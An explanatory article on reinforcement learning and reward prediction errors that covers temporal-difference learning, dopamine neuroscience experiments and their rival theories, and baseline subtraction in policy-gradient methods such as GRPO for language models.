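# Reward, expectation and habituation in machine motivation

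## Rewards, values and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. A learning rule makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone showing the program the right move. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this idea, which is older than computers, to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats that had to solve puzzles, and to his law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop those that lead to unpleasant ones. Engineers now use the same scheme to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants.

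### What "reward" refers to

The word "reward" covers three things that can differ. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of a maze quickly. The *task reward* is a score that expresses this wish. The *training reward* is the number that the learning rule receives at each step. The third is what the robot pursues after training, which neither score determines.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how a training reward can accidentally differ from what the designer wants. The designer wants a robot to escape a maze quickly, and gives it +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. The robot learns to maximise its total reward but never gets any faster, because escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both earn a total of 1. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze fixes this, because the totals are then −10 and −10,000.

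Suppose that every maze in training had its exit in the north-east corner. A robot that has learned to look for exits and a robot that has learned to head north-east would earn the same training reward at every step. They would behave differently only if someone moved the exit. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's goal is to maximise its total reward. This correctly describes the problem that the learning rule works on, but it does not follow that a particular trained system has that goal.

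The gap between task reward and training reward can also be deliberate. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) call these "objective" and "subjective" reward, respectively. They point out that objective rewards are often rare and arrive long after the actions that earned them, so a designer may get better results by training on a different, subjective reward. Sutton and Barto give a similar example from nature. An animal cannot observe its own reproductive fitness, so it cannot use fitness as a learning signal. It learns instead from pleasant tastes, which track nutrition fairly well, at least in the environments where those tastes evolved.

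### Agents, returns and values

In the formal set-up, the *agent* is the learner and decision-maker, and its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* (a position in the maze), takes an *action* (turn left), receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The state should include all information about the past that makes a difference to the future. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

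Sutton and Barto treat the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the robot's casing. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This boundary is a convention for describing the system, and an engineer still has to build the machine to enforce it.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

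G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting would also have solved the maze robot's problem, since with γ = 0.9 an escape on the tenth step would be worth about 0.39 and an escape after ten thousand steps practically nothing. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

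The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from that state onward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. In a maze, for example, the last corridor before the exit yields no reward but has a high value. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and most of the field's methods exist to do this.

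### The temporal-difference error

One way to estimate a value is to wait until the episode is over, add up what came in, and compare the sum with the forecast. Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference methods in 1988, proposed a way to learn without waiting. The agent compares its forecast with the forecast it makes one step later, after it has seen one more reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has entered, and r the reward it received on the way. The result, δ, is the *reward prediction error*, or temporal-difference error. It is positive when things have turned out better than the estimate and negative when they have turned out worse. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

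V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to be home in 15 minutes, but gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. A method that waits for the outcome can calculate the 8-minute error only when the driver gets home. The temporal-difference method can correct the estimate after 10 minutes, when the driver is behind the truck and expects to need 10 more. That makes 20 minutes instead of 15, an error of 5. The remaining 3 minutes of error come from later stretches of road, and the method corrects the estimates for those stretches separately.

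The formula has a precursor in psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. In that model, as Dudhabhate and Costa recount, learning about a cue is proportional to how unexpected the outcome is. This explains blocking, in which a rat that has fully learned that one cue predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with the first, because no error is left to learn from. The Rescorla–Wagner model does not represent time within a trial, but temporal-difference learning applies the same principle from moment to moment.

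### A cue, a delay and a reward

To see how the error behaves, suppose a light comes on, and after a delay a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at 0. As a simplification, the value of the time before the light stays at 0 throughout. Sutton and Barto do the same, arguing that such moments in an animal's life mostly lead to nothing in particular, so their values remain low.

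On the first trial, the estimates don't change until the reward arrives. The reward produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On the second trial, the transition from light to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The reward then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the light also produces an error of 0.25, because it takes the agent from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.25.

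| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the delay begins | Error at the reward | Value of the light afterwards | Value of the delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

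The error at the reward halves with every trial, while the error at the light rises towards 1. Between them, the error at the start of the delay rises and then falls. Apart from rounding, the three errors in each row add up to 1, the whole reward minus the starting forecast of 0. Learning therefore moves the error to the earliest event that predicts the reward, rather than removing it. The error stops at the light because nothing predicts the light. If a bell always rang a moment earlier, the error would move to the bell.

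On the eleventh trial the experimenter leaves the reward out. The light comes on as usual, with an error of 0.989. When the reward fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.999 = −0.999, and the value of the delay falls to about 0.5. If the reward returns on trial twelve, the negative error comes earlier, at about −0.49 when the delay begins, because the delay's value is now lower than the light's. The reward itself is a surprise again, with an error of +0.50. One omission changes the values this much because a learning rate of 0.5 is high, and a smaller α would average over more trials. Neuroscientists later found much the same pattern in recordings from dopamine neurons, whose response shifted to the cue and dipped when the reward was omitted.

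By trial ten, the prediction error at the moment of reward is almost zero, although the training reward is still 1. Sutton and Barto therefore distinguish the *reward signal*, which defines the problem, from the *reinforcement signal*, which drives changes in the agent. In temporal-difference learning, the reinforcement signal is the prediction error, δ.

### From predicting to choosing

The agent in the light example makes no choices. An agent that must choose needs to know what each action is worth, and it cannot work this out from the values of states unless it also knows where each action leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989, estimates the worth of actions directly. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. After each step the agent computes the error δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available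 in the new state, and adds αδ to Q(s, a). Suppose an action has an estimate of 0.2, yields no reward, and leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error is 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34, and the estimate rises to 0.37. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so in a common variant, which Dubey and colleagues use, the agent picks at random a small fraction of the time. Because the formula uses the maximum, the agent learns what the best choices would earn even while it makes some random ones.

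Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy itself, which is typically a neural network. After each batch of experience, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. How high a return is, is best measured by the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If two actions have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5 and the policy picks each half the time, the state's value is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. The update makes the first action more likely and the second less likely, although both lead to some reward. Subtracting V is an example of using a baseline. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice an algorithm can estimate the advantage by the temporal-difference error. If the values are accurate, an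 action's advantage equals the average error it produces. The same error that corrected the forecasts in the light example can therefore also be used to adjust the policy.

When language models learn from rewards, they mostly use policy-gradient methods, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its score becomes the training reward. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers reward correct answers directly. Lambert describes recipes that use both kinds of reward.

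### Four ways for a reward to fade

People say that many good things wear off. The phrase can describe at least four processes, and a company that starts serving its staff free lunch might observe all of them.

After a few weeks, the staff expect the lunch. This is the *learning of an expectation* listed in the table above. The reward has not changed, but the prediction now matches it, so the error is zero. The reward is no less attractive. An agent that chooses by its values pursues a fully predicted reward as readily as before, because the value is highest when the error has reached zero. The staff still turn up at noon, and a cancelled lunch produces a sharp negative error.

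*Satiation* reduces the reward itself. A third plate of food is worth less than the first because the agent is no longer hungry, so r falls whether or not the plate was expected. The reward recovers as hunger returns, and by noon the next day a first plate is worth as much as before. Satiation also changes what the agent should do. If hunger is part of the state, a reinforcement learner can learn to leave the canteen once it has eaten enough, which it would not learn just by coming to expect the food.

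*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a stimulus as it is repeated. A kitchen's extractor fan may make everyone look up on the first day, but a month later hardly anyone notices it. The response weakens with the number of times the sound has occurred, even though the fan has met no need and given no reward. A designer can build a similar rule into a machine by giving it a bonus for reaching a new state and reducing that bonus with every visit.

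*Hedonic adaptation*, also known as the hedonic treadmill, is the return of people's happiness to its usual level after a lasting improvement. A year after the lunches began, the staff may be about as happy with their jobs as they were before, even though the food is as good as ever and they would protest at losing it. Dubey and colleagues call this "habituation" and attribute it to expectations that adapt to current circumstances. If they are right, hedonic adaptation results at least partly from learning what to expect. That is a hypothesis about what human happiness depends on, whereas a ten-line program can compute the temporal-difference error without any such hypothesis.

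## How the brain signals reward that differs from expectation

The evidence that animals learn from prediction errors is older than the temporal-difference formula. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats to press a lever for food, then sounded a noise before an electric shock until the rats stopped pressing whenever they heard it. Next he presented a light and the noise together before the same shock. When he then tried the light alone, these rats mostly kept pressing. Other rats, trained only with the light and noise together, stopped pressing when they saw the light. Both groups had experienced the same pairings of light and shock, so closeness in time cannot be enough for learning. This was the first demonstration of blocking, which the Rescorla–Wagner model later explained.

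Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their rule in 1972:

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in the strength of one cue's association with the outcome, λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The learning rate k depends on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. With λ = 1 and k = 0.3, if the noise already has a strength of 1, the light gains 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0. If both cues start at 0, each gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and both end up near 0.5. If two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual outcome, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and both cues lose strength although the outcome arrives every time. Psychologists have found this effect in animals and call it overexpectation.

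Blocking is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. Terao and Mizunami (2017) point out in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* that it could also arise from competition between cues, with no error involved, though their own experiments on crickets favoured the prediction-error explanation. Experiments that change the outcome when the second cue appears raise another difficulty. A larger reward restores learning about the new cue, as the rule requires. But Dudhabhate and Costa report that a smaller reward, or one with different sensory properties, can also restore it. Under the rule, a smaller reward should make the error negative, and a new flavour of equal value should produce no error. Later work on dopamine ran into the same problem.

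### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons are a small population of midbrain cells. They release dopamine in many parts of the brain, above all in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from these cells in macaque monkeys with the temporal-difference error.

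An unexpected reward, such as a drop of juice, made dopamine neurons fire faster. Once a cue reliably predicted the reward, they fired faster at the cue, and the reward itself no longer changed their firing. When an expected reward failed to come, their firing dropped. Dudhabhate and Costa note that between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in these experiments behaved this way. The exceptions received less attention at the time than they deserved.

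The responses also depend on timing. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning which pictures led to a liquid reward. If the liquid came later than usual, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual moment and rose when the liquid arrived. If it came early, their firing rose when it arrived but did not dip at the usual moment, although the simplest temporal-difference model predicts a dip. To explain this, the model needs an extra assumption, for example that the animal treats the early reward as the end of the trial.

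Researchers have since used several recording methods to find error-like signals in several species. The signals are short, and the 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes increases that last one or two hundred milliseconds. The size of the signals also adjusts to the range of available rewards.

### Producing an error artificially

Recordings can show that the dopamine signal resembles a prediction error, but not that animals learn from it. To test that, experimenters needed to produce the signal themselves. They can do this with optogenetics, in which they give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch those cells on or off with light from an optical fibre. The 2017 review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains how transgenic rodents let experimenters target dopamine cells in this way, with timing precise enough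 to imitate a prediction error.

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used the method on Kamin's design. Their rats first learned that one cue predicted sugar water. The experimenters then added a second cue, which the rats would normally not learn about because they already expected the reward. But when the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, imitating the burst that a surprise would have caused, the rats learned about the second cue. Rats that received the stimulation at other times showed the usual blocking. In later experiments by other researchers, briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effects of a negative error.

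So a dopamine burst can cause learning, but what kind is less clear. On the temporal-difference account, the burst should make the preceding cue more valuable. Alternatively, it might strengthen the link between the cue and whatever comes next, valuable or not. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tested this in rats. The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats learned relationships between events, with and without reward. In all three experiments, the earlier cues gained no value of their own, but the rats did learn to associate them with the later events. Steinberg's result fits either account, because a rat that has learned "this light means sugar" will also go to the sugar dispenser when the light comes on.

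### A circuit that subtracts

To produce a temporal-difference error, the brain has to compare two predictions made a moment apart. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has traced this comparison to a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons, which are striatal cells that have the D1 dopamine receptor.

A natural reward triggers learning across the brain, which makes it hard to tell what one circuit contributes. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, therefore replaced the reward with light that stimulated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They matched the strength of the stimulation to the effect of a small drop of water. Mice smelled one of two odours. Stimulation followed the first odour on 75% of trials, and nothing followed the second. Over days of training, the dopamine signal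 began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come, and its response to the expected stimulation shrank. Meanwhile, the D1 neurons came to respond more strongly to the first odour and stayed active while the mouse waited, but did not respond to the dopamine itself, a pattern that fits a prediction of reward rather than a prediction error.

The second half of the study tested the opposite direction. In mice with no odour training, the experimenters stimulated the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light, such as steady pulses and rising or falling ramps, and measured the resulting dopamine. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. The best mathematical description was a filter that adds recent input and subtracts slightly older input, which accounted for 81% of the variance in data not used to fit it.

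During long, steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its resting level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. The temporal-difference formula predicts this if future rewards count for less than immediate ones. With no reward and a constant value V, the error is γV − V, where γ is the discount factor. This is zero when γ = 1 and negative when γ is smaller. Campbell and colleagues used the dopamine response to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, which means a reward two seconds away counts for 0.28 of an immediate one. One earlier study of mice estimated 0.56, but another estimated about 0.9.

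The loop also matters for natural rewards. When the lateral nucleus accumbens was silenced with a drug, mice that had learned to expect water after an odour showed a weaker dopamine response to the odour and a much larger one to the water, as though they no longer expected the water. The response to unpredicted water did not change.

This is the best evidence so far that the brain contains the machinery for temporal-difference learning, but it has limits. The learned responses to the odour and to the missing stimulation were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Nobody yet knows how the subtraction works. D1 neurons inhibit their targets, so they must cause the initial burst of dopamine indirectly, probably by silencing other inhibitory cells. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) also reports a reservation from Kauê Costa, who co-wrote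 the history cited above, that although the mice moved their faces in anticipation, the experiment did not show that the stimulation changes what an animal chooses. Uchida told Mesa that other mechanisms also support reward learning.

### Learning backwards from the reward

The most developed rival theory reverses the direction of learning. In temporal-difference learning, an animal predicts at every moment how much reward lies ahead. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that the animal instead waits until something important happens, such as a reward, and then looks back to see which cues came before it. In their model, called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" (ANCCR), dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

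The animal first learns p(c|r), how often the cue c precedes the reward r. To act, it needs p(r|c), how often the reward follows the cue. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c)

Suppose a tone precedes 90% of rewards, but tones are twice as common as rewards. The chance that a given tone is followed by a reward is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* is a reply from a scientist whose group ran one of the experiments in dispute. In that experiment, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters teleported them closer to it or farther away. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back, so it followed the change in value. According to the essay, ANCCR does not reproduce this result when its code runs on the same task, although Jeong and colleagues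 had claimed that it does. It also does not naturally explain why dopamine dips further when a missing reward had a 90% chance of arriving than when it had a 10% chance. The essay also objects that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple temporal-difference models. This objection is fair, but a theory becomes harder to refute as it allows more variants.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, directly tested the two theories. They gave mice extra rewards between trials, which made the cue less informative about when reward would come. Both the anticipatory licking and the dopamine response to the cue weakened. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither weakened. ANCCR had trouble explaining this difference. A temporal-difference model could explain it if the model represented the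 time between trials in a way that let the animal learn to expect the unannounced rewards then.

### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

Namboodiri's group then found a result that temporal-difference models had not predicted. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water, and varied only the time between trials. They counted the trials before each mouse began to lick when it heard the tone. The last column below is the product of the first two and leaves out the few seconds that each trial lasted.

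| Time between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the wait between trials was 30 to 600 seconds, the mice needed about an hour and a half to learn, whether they had received nine rewards or 176 in that time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials in the 60-second group and after 3.6 in the 600-second group. The rule failed when the wait was an hour, for which it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

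Psychologists have long known that spaced practice works better than cramming, but Burke and colleagues ruled out several familiar explanations for the result. Mice given six trials a day at 60-second intervals learned as slowly per trial as those given fifty, so having fewer rewards per day did not explain it. Leaving mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards did not help them learn, and playing extra tones during the long waits did not hinder learning.

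The most informative variation kept the tones 60 seconds apart but rewarded only half of them. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the roughly 44 expected if the time between rewards sets the speed of learning, and well below the roughly 91 expected if the time between tones does. However, two of the ten mice never learned to lick at the tone.

ANCCR predicts this proportionality because it holds that an animal updates its associations only when a reward arrives. When rewards are rare, the animal must learn more from each one to cover the same stretch of past experience. The prediction's success is more impressive because, as *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports, Namboodiri had expected the first experiments to prove it wrong.

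I see the spacing result as a gap in the prediction-error account more than a refutation of it. The temporal-difference formula doesn't specify the learning rate α, so α could grow with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried such a model and found that it fitted the behaviour approximately, but they regard the addition as arbitrary.

A second finding is harder to reconcile with the model. In the mice that received half of the rewards, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at a missing reward emerged only after about 107. The order was reversed in the worked example of the light and the delay. There, the delay gained value before the light did, so an omission would have produced a negative error before the light produced a positive one. Burke and colleagues concede that a modified model could fit if animals first learn that a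 reward is coming and only later learn when it is due.

### Movement instead of reward

Other challenges concern what dopamine neurons respond to. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, the rear part, which receives auditory input. Mice heard mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. In the front of the striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned away from the side being recorded and hardly responded to the reward.

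This signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, so it did not simply reflect movement. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger signal again. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal. The experimenters conclude that dopamine in the tail carries an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly it was predicted to take it. If a mouse turns left after a certain tone and the predicted strength of that turn is 0.8, the error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Learning from this error builds habits, because it makes the turn more predictable next time, whether or not it was a good idea.

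The stimulation experiments support this reading. When light triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. Action errors carry no information about which port gives a reward, so Greenstreet and colleagues propose that mice first use reward errors to learn the right action, and action errors then make that choice stable. Their result limits the reward account to certain dopamine pathways.

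Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, go further and reject it for the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain where it has been most successful. Experimenters usually fix a mouse's head in place to record from its brain, but the mouse still pushes against the apparatus. Bakhurin and colleagues measured these pushes with force sensors. Some dopamine neurons were active when the mouse pushed forward and others when it pushed backward, even outside the task. The neurons' firing changed with the size and probability of the reward and when the reward was omitted, but variations in force and licking fully accounted for these changes. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons immediately altered the mouse's movements but did not affect its learning.

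This is an important objection to many studies, since a mouse that expects more sugar will also lean towards the spout differently. An earlier paper on the force-sensing method, *A Head-Fixation System for Continuous Monitoring of Force Generated During Behavior*, had already found that neural activity in this area often followed changes in force from trial to trial. But movement explains some of the other results poorly. Campbell and colleagues saw the error-like dopamine changes even in mice that showed no detectable change in movement after the odour. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens, mouth movements increased after both predicted and unpredicted water, but the dopamine response grew only for predicted water. Steinberg's unblocking is also hard to reconcile with a signal that has no effect on learning.

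Dopamine's role in learning is compatible with a direct role in behaviour. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, combined data analysis with modelling and found that in the best account, dopamine both changes what the animal has learned and directly affects how it responds to the cue. If this is right, an immediate change in behaviour after a dopamine manipulation does not prove that the animal has learned something, and many older experiments need to be re-examined.

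### Why dopamine ramps up

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the striatum can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Under the basic theory, dopamine should not rise, because each step towards a predicted reward is itself predicted. One explanation is that the rise represents value, or the motivation to keep going, rather than prediction error.

Another explanation keeps the error and changes the shape of the value estimate. Suppose there is no discounting and the brain's estimates at four successive positions are 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 1. The differences between them are 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the error grows with every step. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak to the classical model. For it to work, something must stop learning from flattening the curve. For example, the way the brain represents distance to the goal might force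 the estimates into this shape. Alternatively, the animal may use a mental map to work out how good the next position is, while its slower, learned values lag behind. The error would then persist until the learned values caught up.

The teleport experiment counts against the idea that dopamine ramps reflect only value. If they did, dopamine should have moved to a new level after a jump and continued from there, without the brief extra response. But neither explanation obviously accounts for the finding in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, with either a short or a long wait between runs. They reached similar speeds before the reward in both conditions, yet dopamine ramped up only when the wait was short. As in the study by Burke and colleagues, the time between trials mattered, and most temporal-difference models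 of a single trial leave that time out.

### Wanting and liking

All these theories concern learning or action and explain little about pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1980s that reward has at least two components, which the brain produces separately. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour. Wanting depends on dopamine, and Berridge considers it a mistake to call dopamine the pleasure chemical, as journalists often do.

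Berridge measures liking in animals by their facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in their striatum. These rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as other rats when experimenters put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with a genetic change that leaves more dopamine between their neurons go after sweet food more eagerly, but they show no more signs of enjoying it. Injecting opioid drugs into one small part of the nucleus accumbens does increase lip-licking.

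Lip-licking is a reflex-like reaction, and no facial measure can establish what a rat feels. The argument still holds, because whatever these reactions measure can vary separately from the effort the animal will make for the food.

A standard reinforcement learning agent has no such separation. A single number, r, represents how good an outcome is, and the agent chooses what to pursue using the values it learns from r. The agent can't keep receiving the full r from sugar while having no inclination to get it, unless its learning or choice rule is faulty.

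Storing one learned value per cue also cannot explain how rats behaved in an experiment on salt. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to create a salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt in their new condition. The lever's learned value was still negative, because no prediction error had occurred that could have corrected it. A more elaborate agent could behave like these rats if it remembered which outcome the lever predicts and recalculated the value of that outcome to a body short of salt.

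Dopamine recordings suggest the same. Dudhabhate and Costa describe studies in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another of similar value, and others in which dopamine responses to a food fell as soon as the animal stopped valuing it. Several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons compute prediction errors for different features of an outcome. If so, dopamine neurons would still signal prediction errors, but those errors would not always concern a single quantity.

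### Where the first reward comes from

Every version of the prediction-error account takes the reward as given. The temporal-difference formula explains how a cue for juice becomes valuable, but not why juice itself is valuable. Campbell and colleagues didn't need to address this question because they chose what would count as a reward and delivered it through an optical fibre.

An animal has no experimenter to define its rewards, so something in its brain must treat sugar, warmth or the end of pain as good before it has learned anything. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem appear to assign much of this innate value. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

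## Subtracting the expected reward during learning

A prediction error is the reward an agent received minus the reward it expected. Engineers also use this kind of subtraction more widely, taking an expected reward, or baseline, away from the received reward before the agent learns from it, mainly to make learning faster and steadier. Whether this changes what the agent ends up doing depends on what they subtract and what they subtract it from.

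### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent samples an action a, receives a reward r, and changes each parameter θ of its policy in proportion to

r × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

The derivative is positive if a higher θ makes the action more likely. With a baseline b, the agent uses r − b in place of r. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, this changes the update by −b times the following sum:

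Σ π(a) × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ = Σ ∂π(a)/∂θ = ∂(Σ π(a))/∂θ = ∂1/∂θ = 0

The first step works because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. The sum is then zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. The baseline may differ from state to state, but it must not depend on which action the agent took.

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the actions earn 101 and 99. Raising the policy parameter θ makes the better action more likely, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for that action and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, the update is +50.5 when the agent samples the better action and −49.5 when it samples the worse one. The average of +0.5 is in the right direction, but each update mostly reinforces whichever action the agent just took. It would take 10,000 samples to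 shrink the standard error to the size of that average. With a baseline of 100, the rewards become +1 and −1, and the update is +0.5 for either action, so the average stays the same and the updates no longer vary.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

For language models, the obvious baseline is the expected score of an answer to the given prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, trains a second network to estimate it. That network is about as large as the language model itself, as *CRAFT* (2026) points out, so it takes up a great deal of memory. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each prompt several times, and the training code compares each answer with the group:

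advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table applies the formula to groups of four answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The top row is the example that *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses to explain the method.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
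| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. In the last two rows, the model learns nothing from the scores, whether all four answers succeed or all four fail, because the formula measures only differences within the group. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

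The group mean slightly breaks the condition in the proof, because it includes the score of the answer it is used to judge. The effect is small for plain subtraction. The distance of an answer's score from the mean of all G scores is (1 − 1/G) times its distance from the mean of the others, so with four answers the average update keeps its direction but is a quarter shorter. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that in a multi-turn version that also divides by the standard deviation, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G. Bista describes a variant called leave-one-out, which avoids the problem by averaging only the other answers' scores.

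In late 2026 GRPO is still the usual starting point. *CRAFT* calls it the de facto choice for training models to reason, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a typical set-up with eight answers per prompt. Researchers disagree more about the details, such as whether to divide by the standard deviation. With the division, four answers that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80 get advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 1 and 0. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) only subtracts the mean because its reward, which scores how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, varies continuously. Dr.GRPO, a popular variant on which *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds, also drops the division.

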